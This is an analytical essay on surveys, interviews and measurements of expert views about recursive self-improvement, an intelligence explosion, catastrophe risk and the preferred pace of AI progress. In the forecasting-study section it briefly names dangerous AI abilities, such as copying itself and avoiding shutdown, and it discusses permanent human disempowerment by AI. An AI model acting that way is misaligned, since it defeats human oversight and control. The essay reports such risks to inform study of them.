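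The question also doesn't specify what would cause superintelligence. A person who expects companies to reach it by buying ever larger computers could answer 90 percent without believing that machines will redesign themselves. So the two-year figure is only a rough guide to how many experts expect an intelligence explosion. The thirty-year figure is a worse guide, because thirty years leaves time for gradual progress.

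### Three questions about an explosion

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked about an intelligence explosion more directly, putting three related questions to different groups of respondents. Between 282 and 299 of the 2,778 respondents answered each question.

In one question, respondents judged how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and within five years this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster.

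| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of 299 respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

Of these researchers, 53 percent give the argument about an even chance or better, including 29 percent who think it likely. A supporter of the Singularity could truthfully cite the first figure, and a sceptic the second. The median probability is a little over 40 percent, so the group leans slightly against the argument, with no strong majority either way.

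Even a respondent who answered "quite likely" did not necessarily predict an explosion. The argument is conditional, so a person can accept it while doubting that AI will ever do nearly all research. It also requires a large speedup, and AI that made technology advance five times faster would not satisfy it.

The other two questions asked respondents to assume that HLMI exists. One was about a dramatic increase, for example tenfold, in the rate of global technological progress. The other was about machines vastly better than humans at all professions, which AI Impacts explained as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper".

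| Event after HLMI | Median for 2 years | Median for 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically | 20% | 80% |
| Machines become vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

The two-year medians match or slightly exceed Müller and Bostrom's. But AI Impacts defines HLMI more strictly, so its respondents were judging a further leap from a much higher starting point.

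Both answers are also conditional on HLMI arriving. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047, and a 10 percent chance of vastly better machines within two years of its arrival, gives the whole sequence a 5 percent chance.

### Whether the answers fit together

The argument and the question about technological progress are about nearly the same event, a tenfold speed-up, with different time limits. If the probability rises in a straight line from 20 percent at two years to 80 percent at thirty, it is 26 percent after five years. If it rises faster at first, it is about 35 percent. The median for the argument was a few points higher than that, probably because the argument is only that the feedback loop "could" have this effect.

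It is harder to explain why respondents thought a dramatic speed-up more likely than vastly better machines. Ten years at ten times the usual speed would bring a century's worth of technological progress. Anyone who expects that should also expect machines to improve enormously, unless the speed-up comes near the end of the thirty years or does not extend to AI. The lower figure for machines is even stranger when cost is considered. A machine whose running cost halved every two years would be more than 30,000 times cheaper after thirty years, and so would count as vastly cheaper even if it became no more intelligent.

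Nobody answered both questions, so no individual contradicted himself. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have held similar views on average. Most likely, many respondents skimmed over "vastly cheaper" and pictured a godlike intellect, which they thought less likely than fast technological progress. If so, the 60 percent is a fair measure of belief in superintelligence, though it doesn't accurately answer the question AI Impacts wrote.

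### Interviews with 25 researchers

The best source for researchers' reasons, which survey answers do not include, is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025.

Field and colleagues recruited seven of the 25 participants by searching for papers with phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Eight came from conference workshops, including one on models that improve themselves without human supervision. The remaining ten came through recommendations and professional contacts, some of them from MATS, an AI safety training programme that also funded the study. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and five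 were at other companies and nonprofits. Field and colleagues describe them all as leading researchers, though five were PhD students.

People who publish on self-improvement or attend workshops about it probably take it more seriously than other researchers do. The interviewers tried to offset this by asking participants to recommend people who might disagree with them, and made no claim about consensus in the field.

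Severin Field read the transcripts and devised the themes by himself. To sort participants into categories, such as how seriously they took the risk, the team gave the transcripts one at a time to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which could also answer "unsure". The team did not measure how often a second human coder would agree with Field. Some participants came from Anthropic, so a product of one of the companies under discussion helped to classify the opinions. The classifications could still be right, but they need an independent check.

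Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many reasoned that it would worsen every other risk by speeding up progress in general, or that laws and institutions would not adapt in time. Yet 16 of the 25 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 both worried about automated research and doubted that it would set off an explosion. It would therefore be a mistake to count all 20 as believers in an intelligence explosion.

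The doubts were mostly about bottlenecks. Eleven participants mentioned computing power, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. A PhD student pointed out that even experts with decades of experience find this hard, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data, while valuable ideas are rare exceptions. The student still accepted that AI would speed up its own development, and expected it to find much more efficient ways of training models within a year or two, but doubted that current language models could produce the ideas that change a field.

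A company researcher raised a different objection, saying that people talk about self-improvement as if somebody will one day try it and succeed, but that it is already happening and will continue gradually. Much like François Chollet, this researcher accepts recursive self-improvement but rejects an intelligence explosion.

### How many denied it

Field and colleagues give two counts of participants who rejected self-improvement altogether. When discussing its possible limits, they write that "all but one acknowledged the possibility", but when later discussing risk, they write that "only two participants clearly dismissed the premise" that AI systems could achieve it.

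The passages concern slightly different things. The earlier one is about how capable a system must be before it can improve itself without people. One of the two who dismissed the premise may have accepted that such improvement was possible in principle but thought the scenario unrealistic. Or Field, coding alone, may have classified one ambiguous interview differently in two places. The paper doesn't identify the people, so the published text shows only that 23 or 24 of the 25 accepted at least the possibility.

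Two participants, a postdoctoral fellow and a PhD student, disliked the term "intelligence explosion". Everyone else was willing to discuss an explosion, or at least speculate about one, as the natural result of automating AI research. These two may be the ones who dismissed the premise, but they could have disliked the term without denying what it describes.

The other counts are approximate too. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly keep advanced research systems for themselves, but in the main text only half of the 20 clear answers fall in that category.

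The 16 sceptical transcripts show how little this number says about whether they expected an explosion.

### Laboratories and universities

All the researchers from leading AI companies said that they and their colleagues regularly discussed recursive improvement and that their leaders encouraged it, while academics had often given it little thought. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, but academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. However, one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and the researcher who expected gradual change worked at a company.

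Participants suggested several causes. A former company researcher said that people inside the laboratories remember what the systems could do two and four years earlier, and which objections proved false. Others said that firm believers leave universities to join the companies. Sceptics added that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Academics must satisfy reviewers who reward criticism, and their field has a long record of broken promises. One PhD student said that anybody who raises the subject at a university risks ridicule as "a bit of a crackpot".

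Only close experience of the technology would make the company researchers better judges. Recruitment and financial incentives could produce the same divide even if those researchers knew nothing that outsiders didn't. If fear of ridicule leads academics to hide their real opinions, some public sceptics may accept more than they admit, as the supporters suspect, but we can't tell from one student's remark how common this is.

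The divide may also be partly national. A professor from China said that people there did not think an intelligence explosion was possible, and that Chinese companies mainly wanted to make money from applications. Several participants described similar scepticism in Germany and Britain. Field and colleagues call these comparisons speculative because so few of the interviews came from outside the United States.

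### The laboratories' own figures

Since those interviews, AI has taken over a good deal of the work of AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see this as the beginning of Good's feedback loop. Others compare AI to earlier tools that made people more productive, such as spreadsheets and modern programming languages.

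The companies have published several measures, which Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, bring together:

- Anthropic reported that AI "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. This means that AI completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the work.
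- Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, as of November.
- OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday, also as of November.

These figures measure activity, and a company can write ten times as much code without making ten times as many discoveries. Pistillo and colleagues warn that they may measure quantity over quality, and that how they relate to research progress is uncertain.

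The remaining human work can limit the whole process. If machines do a share *a* of the work instantly, and people do the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole goes

1 / (1 − a)

times as fast. With *a* at 26 percent, that is only 1.35 times. At 90 percent it is ten times, and at 99 percent a hundred times. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, and Pistillo and colleagues apply it to AI research. Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input.

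The formula explains why extensive automation may so far have produced only a modest speed-up, as sceptics would expect. It also implies that automating the last tasks would bring the largest gains, so a modest speed-up today is poor evidence against a large one later. The numbers are only illustrative, because AI also helps with work that people lead, and research tasks don't form a single sequence.

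### The September 2026 paper

The warning from Hinton, Bengio and company scientists that Stan reported comes from *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

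Their argument starts from the fact that software can be copied. Only thousands of researchers now work on the most advanced AI. If AI systems could do this work, companies could run enough copies to add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and those copies would help build better successors.

Whether this workforce would grow faster than research gets harder is the question that Chollet's comparison with science left open. 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, explains that the paper measures the balance between the two with a number r, the returns to research effort. In a simple version of such a model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and every doubling of the total research done so far doubles the systems' ability r times. Each doubling of ability then takes

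2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The doublings therefore come faster and faster if r is above 1, and more and more slowly if it is below 1.

Estimates from the history of three areas of AI research put r between about 1.2 and 1.9. In the simple model, each doubling would take 89 percent as long as the previous one if r is 1.2, and 72 percent as long if r is 1.9. According to 董, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation with similar returns could make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half.

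The condition "with similar returns" is the weak point. Human researchers achieved those returns while their supply of computers was also growing, but a sudden workforce of millions would have to share the existing machines. If doubling the workforce without adding hardware makes research only about 41 percent faster, then half of r, rather than r, has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Half of the estimated range is 0.6 to 0.95, so progress would slow down. Unless the historical estimates already allow for scarce hardware, they don't settle whether an explosion would happen.

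Chan and colleagues acknowledge that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a report on a Greek technology site. In the summary on GovAI's website, they write that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback loop could overcome such obstacles, which is still a much weaker claim than Good's.

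The paper shows that some very prominent researchers take the explosion seriously, including people who run research at the companies concerned. It can't show how many others agree, because people who disagree with a paper rarely sign it. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was not among the authors.

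According to 董, Hinton wrote on 3 October that the idea of such an explosion is old, but that many leading researchers have only recently come to believe it could happen soon. If Hinton is right, the 2023 survey probably understates present agreement. But this is one scientist's impression, and a new survey would be better evidence.

### Outside measurement at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation it had carried out inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the investigators worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data, interviews with staff and results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true factor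 could be from 1.3 to 3.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main measurement, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess, which it considered very uncertain, was that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI assistance alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72.

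Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR called these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in May about an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, citing its framing and small sample.

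One of the people Field interviewed in 2025 suggested watching for a tenfold gain in AI researchers' productivity as a sign of automated research. Anthropic has passed that milestone by its employees' estimates, but its measured progress has only doubled. Relying on self-reported milestones could therefore make it look as if an intelligence explosion has started when it hasn't.

The results still surprised some experts. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The public could also have missed the acceleration, because the trend is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. This partly supports the company researchers who told Field that they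 could see more than outsiders. But they gave those interviews before the acceleration that METR measured, so they were predicting it rather than reporting it.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the figure. The benchmarks cover tasks whose results are easy to check, and performance on these may improve faster than research judgement. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, defended the redactions by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster, but he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating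 AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed on some points, though the group believed that the rate had doubled.

In September, Ramez Naam estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His estimate now looks less secure because METR had data that he lacked, but METR has not refuted it. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising, and a single doubling does not show that it will. If the pace doubled every year, it would reach ten times the old rate a little over three years after the first doubling began. If AI assistance brought a one-off gain, as spreadsheets did for accountants, the pace would stay at twice the old rate.

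METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but said it was not confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. The AI Futures Project is less hesitant. According to the title of its November update, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, the intelligence explosion will apparently happen in 2027 "after all".

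## Surveys on whether the outcome would be good and how fast to go

Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 and dreads it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as "scared, sad, and angry". Like Bill Joy before him, he takes the event seriously and objects to the outcome. The supporters' claim implies that this combination is common among critics. To measure how common it is, a researcher must ask each person both whether the event will happen and whether it would be welcome.

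### Why two totals are not enough

Suppose 100 people answer both questions. Seventy expect machines to surpass people, and 60 would welcome it. Both invented groups below have these totals.

| | Group A: would welcome it | Group A: would not | Group B: would welcome it | Group B: would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects it | 60 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Does not expect it | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Each group contains 40 people who would not welcome the event. In group B, all 40 accept the supporters' forecast that it will happen. In group A, only ten accept the forecast and the other 30 reject it. A newspaper that printed only the totals would report the same two numbers for both groups.

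We can infer more from totals when one of them is very high or very low. If 97 of the 100 expected the event, at least 37 of the 40 who would not welcome it must have expected it, because only three people did not expect it.

Such a table also sorts everyone into yes or no. Someone who gives the event a 45 percent chance and thinks it could be wonderful or disastrous doesn't fit well in either group. Many AI researchers seem to hold roughly this view.

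### Hopes and fears in the same person

In the 2023 ESPAI round, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. These ranged from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. Grace and colleagues report that 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of that group, 48 percent still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, while 59 percent of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one.

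These figures do pair two answers from the same person, though both are about whether the outcome would be good. AI Impacts concluded that few respondents are confident optimists or pessimists. Of the 68 percent who were optimists, 48 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and these worried optimists make up about a third of the whole sample. Since 58 percent of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least that chance, about four in five of those who weren't optimists must have done so. Worry is therefore more common among the non-optimists, but it is also common among the optimists.

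Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist, so even a researcher who thinks it impossible could say how it would affect the world. The 68 percent figure therefore doesn't show that anyone expects HLMI.

The individual answers to the 2023 survey would give much better evidence about the supporters' claim than any pair of published averages. The forum post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* links to the full anonymised set. Of the 2,778 respondents, 2,704 answered the value question and 1,714 gave dates for HLMI, so at least 1,640 did both. By the same arithmetic, at least 225 answered the value question and also judged the argument for an intelligence explosion. A researcher could fill in the four cells for each event after deciding what counts as expecting it, such as giving HLMI at least an even chance within 50 years.

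### The chance of catastrophe

AI Impacts also asks for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. In the December 2024 round, the mean answer was 18.3 percent and the median 10 percent, according to Portfolio. A year earlier, the mean was 16.2 percent and the median 5 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that asked an audience at Harvard a similar question.

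The median doubled while the mean hardly moved. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to jump from one round number to the next. In 2023, 47 percent of those who got this wording answered 10 percent or more. In 2024, 51 percent did so across the three versions of the question that AI Impacts used. A small change in the share of people answering 10 percent or more can therefore move the median from 5 to 10, so the doubling is poor evidence that researchers became twice as afraid.

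Aaron Scher of MIRI described the new median as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" in an interview reported in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). That is a stronger claim than the survey supports, because the question also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. AI Impacts did not ask respondents to divide their probability between the two outcomes.

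A high answer doesn't commit anyone to the Singularity either, since people could use an AI far less capable than themselves to design a virus. In 2023, 73 percent of those asked thought that dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 86 percent said the same of false information such as deepfakes. False information again came first in 2024, at 83 percent, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

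Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, whose answers suggested that existential threats were not their main worry. Portfolio describes a study of that size in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their primary concern when they could answer in their own words. This doesn't contradict ESPAI, because a researcher may see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe this century and still usually worry more about disinformation or lost jobs.

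Researchers can also consider other people's fears mistaken and still have their own. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 researchers about concerns over future risks, and 55 percent said these came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. If these respondents resembled the full sample, at least 13 percent of the 671 held that view and also gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5 percent or more.

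Some experts decline to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI will cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 percent. Others thought the risk low and the evidence very weak. A third group said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate, so they can't be counted as expecting either a good or a bad outcome.

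### How fast researchers want to go

ESPAI also asks which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred pace | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 35% | 34% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Faster | 39% | 34% |
| "Much slower" (included in slower) | 5% | 9% |

In 2024 the researchers were almost evenly divided over whether progress should be faster or slower, and neither side had a majority. Support for faster progress had fallen a little, and the small group that wanted much slower progress had nearly doubled. The researchers agreed far more about safety research, which 72 percent wanted society to prioritise more.

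The pace of AI progress a researcher prefers depends on both a forecast and a value judgement, so wanting to slow down does not show that someone expects the Singularity and fears it. They might instead be worried about deepfakes or unemployment. Someone who thinks human-level machines are two centuries away can want faster progress because they see little danger in the next five years.

People answering the question must also assume that any change in speed affects all projects equally. This removes the most common objection to slowing down, that a rival would pull ahead. A researcher who prefers slower progress everywhere might still oppose a law that slowed only her own country or employer.

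### An experiment with opponents

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute came closer to pairing the two judgements when it ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of eleven people. The "concerned" group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by other members of the effective altruism movement. The sceptical group were nine superforecasters and two specialists.

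For eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. They had to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The term covered both extinction and a collapse that would keep the population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years.

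| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups gave almost the same probability to powerful AI, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. The sceptics' estimate was very slightly higher, yet the groups' final estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. At least six of the eleven sceptics gave powerful AI a chance of 90 percent or more, and one of them wrote that AIs "could (and likely will) eventually have massive power".

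On the first event, then, these critics behaved much as supporters say critics do. But the sceptics thought AI would then take far longer than the concerned group expected to develop abilities well beyond people's in every relevant field. Some of them argued that a long tail of tasks would still need people, or that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe harm. Their median date for AI displacing people was 405 years later than the concerned group's. They forecast powerful AI by 2100 and displacement around 2450, which would leave people in charge for about three and a half centuries, too long for the change to count as an intelligence explosion.

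They also disagreed about whether AI systems would commonly develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. These disputes are about what would happen once powerful AI existed, not about dates or what is desirable, since neither group wanted humanity to go extinct. The supporters' description of critics leaves these disputes out.

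Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes, questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. To see how a crux works, take a concerned participant who puts catastrophe at 25 percent. She thinks some reassuring discovery has a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate drops to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7. Her average expectation is still

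0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 ≈ 25 percent,

but she expects to learn a lot. One of the best actual cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even that answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

So most of the disagreement came from more basic beliefs than their expectations about events by 2030. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after people arrived. By the end each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but neither had changed its views much. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to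 the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had told them.

The groups nearly agreed about the risk over a thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) takes this as its main lesson, saying that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale. But the sceptics' 30 percent is easy to overstate, because it includes a halving of the population or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10, as well as extinction, even if the decline took eight centuries.

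This is the best direct test of the claim so far, because the researchers sorted people by attitude first and then asked both groups about the same event. But they sorted people by how dangerous they thought AI was, so someone who believed in the Singularity and expected it to go well could have been placed among the sceptics. A person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe is also only a rough measure of whether they would welcome powerful AI, since they may dislike a future in which everyone survives. Rosenberg and colleagues note that not every participant would necessarily regard displacement by AI as bad. The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common either position is. It is good evidence that informed sceptics may expect very capable machines, and it counts against the claim that only dates and values then remain in dispute.

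### The Cybernews poll

The news site Cybernews used one questionnaire to ask about the Singularity's main events, whether they would be good and how fast to go. Its 103 respondents, who answered online between 1 and 9 October 2026, had all written or contributed to papers on AI, including unreviewed preprints. The percentages below come from Playtech, and the head counts are calculated from them.

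| Subject | Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Already exists | 22.3% | 23 |
| AGI | Within five years | 43.7% | 45 |
| AGI | Can't be achieved | 3.9% | 4 |
| AI that improves itself | Already exists | 26.2% | 27 |
| AI that improves itself | Never | 2.9% | 3 |
| Long-term effect on humanity | Very or fairly good | 48.5% | 50 |
| Long-term effect on humanity | Somewhat or extremely bad | 29.1% | 30 |
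| Pace of the most advanced AI | Slow it down | 39.2% | 40 |
| Pace of the most advanced AI | Pause it for a time | 15.7% | 16 |

Even without a cross-table, the totals show that few of the 30 respondents who expected a bad effect thought these events impossible, because so few people answered "never". Of those 30, at least 26 did not rule out AGI, and at least 27 did not rule out AI that improves itself.

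Sixty-eight people thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 35 did not. Anywhere from none to all of the 30 pessimists could be among those 35. The totals therefore show that most pessimists did not rule out AGI, but not that any of them expected it soon.

The definitions were also easy to meet. AGI had to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The 23 respondents who thought AGI already existed were applying this standard, which is much weaker than ESPAI's HLMI. Self-improvement had to continue with little human involvement, but it didn't have to get faster each time, as it would in an intelligence explosion.

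Almost two thirds of respondents found it very or somewhat plausible, though not necessarily likely, that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that more than four in ten saw at least a 10 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century, which is close to the ESPAI result.

The sample is weak. Playtech does not report how many researchers Cybernews invited or how it found them, so readers can't tell how the 103 respondents differ from those who didn't reply. Even in a random sample, four people calling AGI impossible would be consistent with a true share of roughly 1 to 10 percent, and the 48.5 percent could be off by about ten points either way. Nearly 44 percent of the respondents came from Europe. They also answered a few weeks after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned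 with a warning about human extinction, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, took the poll as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners, and reported that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is accurate if "stopping" includes a temporary pause. The combined 55 percent is well above the 34 percent of ESPAI respondents who preferred a slower pace in 2024. Opinion may have shifted in those two years, but Cybernews also surveyed different people and asked what should happen, whereas ESPAI asked what would make its respondents optimistic.

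### Statements that people sign

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak signed it. The signatories took superintelligence seriously and objected to developing it under present conditions. An open letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", concerned the speed of development, and a person can support a slower pace without wanting the work to end.

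Some people who build these systems hold a similar view. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, which takes the estimate from a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. He stays in his job because he believes his work reduces the risk. In the same series, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance at about half. All three expect very powerful machines and don't simply welcome them, but hardly anyone would call them critics of the Singularity in the sense that Steven Pinker was one.

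Statements and interviews can show that some well-informed people hold a view, but not how many do. A survey researcher knows how many people she invited and can compare those who answered with those who didn't, but a petition has no list of the people who read it without signing. A thousand signatures would suggest much broader agreement if 1,500 researchers had read the text than if 100,000 had.

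People who sign a statement also endorse its whole text and give no probabilities. A signatory of the October 2025 statement might think superintelligence is certain by 2030, or might give it a 5 percent chance this century and consider that enough to justify a ban.

People who care most about a danger are also the most likely to volunteer their views on it. The Harvard study shows how large this effect might be. Before a public event on AI's existential risk, audience members answered a question adapted from ESPAI. Their median answer was in the 40–60 percent band, compared with 5 percent among researchers surveyed in 2023. The study attributes the difference partly to self-selection in the audience, but also to small changes in wording, the use of bands instead of exact numbers, and more than two years of progress in AI.

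Organisers usually start with people they know, which narrows the range of opinion further. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety team members are overrepresented. Mother Jones describes the people who warn most loudly as a small circle whose premises other experts hotly contest. It adds that even within this circle, most people expect the extreme dangers to be a few years away rather than a few months.

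The views of people who don't sign are just as hard to count. Some disagree with the letter, while others never saw it, object to one clause or don't want trouble with an employer. Yann LeCun, who has called fears of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown, has made his reasons public, but most researchers who don't sign a letter never explain why.

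## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Everyone asked to sign a petition sees the same text, so the result doesn't show how many people would have signed a slightly different one. Survey researchers can measure the effect of wording by writing two versions of a question, giving each respondent one of them at random and comparing the answers. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so if their answers differ greatly, the wording is the likely cause. AI Impacts has included such comparisons in every round of ESPAI, and the largest difference it has found is several times the change in the HLMI date between 2016 and 2024.

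### Every task or every job

AI Impacts asks about human-level machines in two ways. Some respondents get the HLMI question, which is about every task. Others get one about the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates below are the years in which the aggregate forecast reaches a 50 percent probability. The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio.

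| Answers collected | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In every round, respondents put FAOL more than half a century later than HLMI, although the two events should nearly coincide. A dentist, for example, examines teeth, drills them, calms nervous patients and writes up records. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these, and therefore the dentist's whole job. The same goes for every other occupation, so HLMI seems to imply FAOL. If anything, FAOL should come slightly earlier, because there are tasks that nobody does for a living.

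*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different participants answered the two questions, so the gap does not require any one respondent to be inconsistent. A person could also defend part of the gap by arguing that a job is more than a list of tasks, since somebody has to decide what to do next, notice when a case is unusual and take responsibility for the result. Strictly speaking, those are tasks too, and "every task" covers them. But a respondent who took "task" to mean a small, self-contained piece of work could sensibly expect HLMI decades before FAOL.

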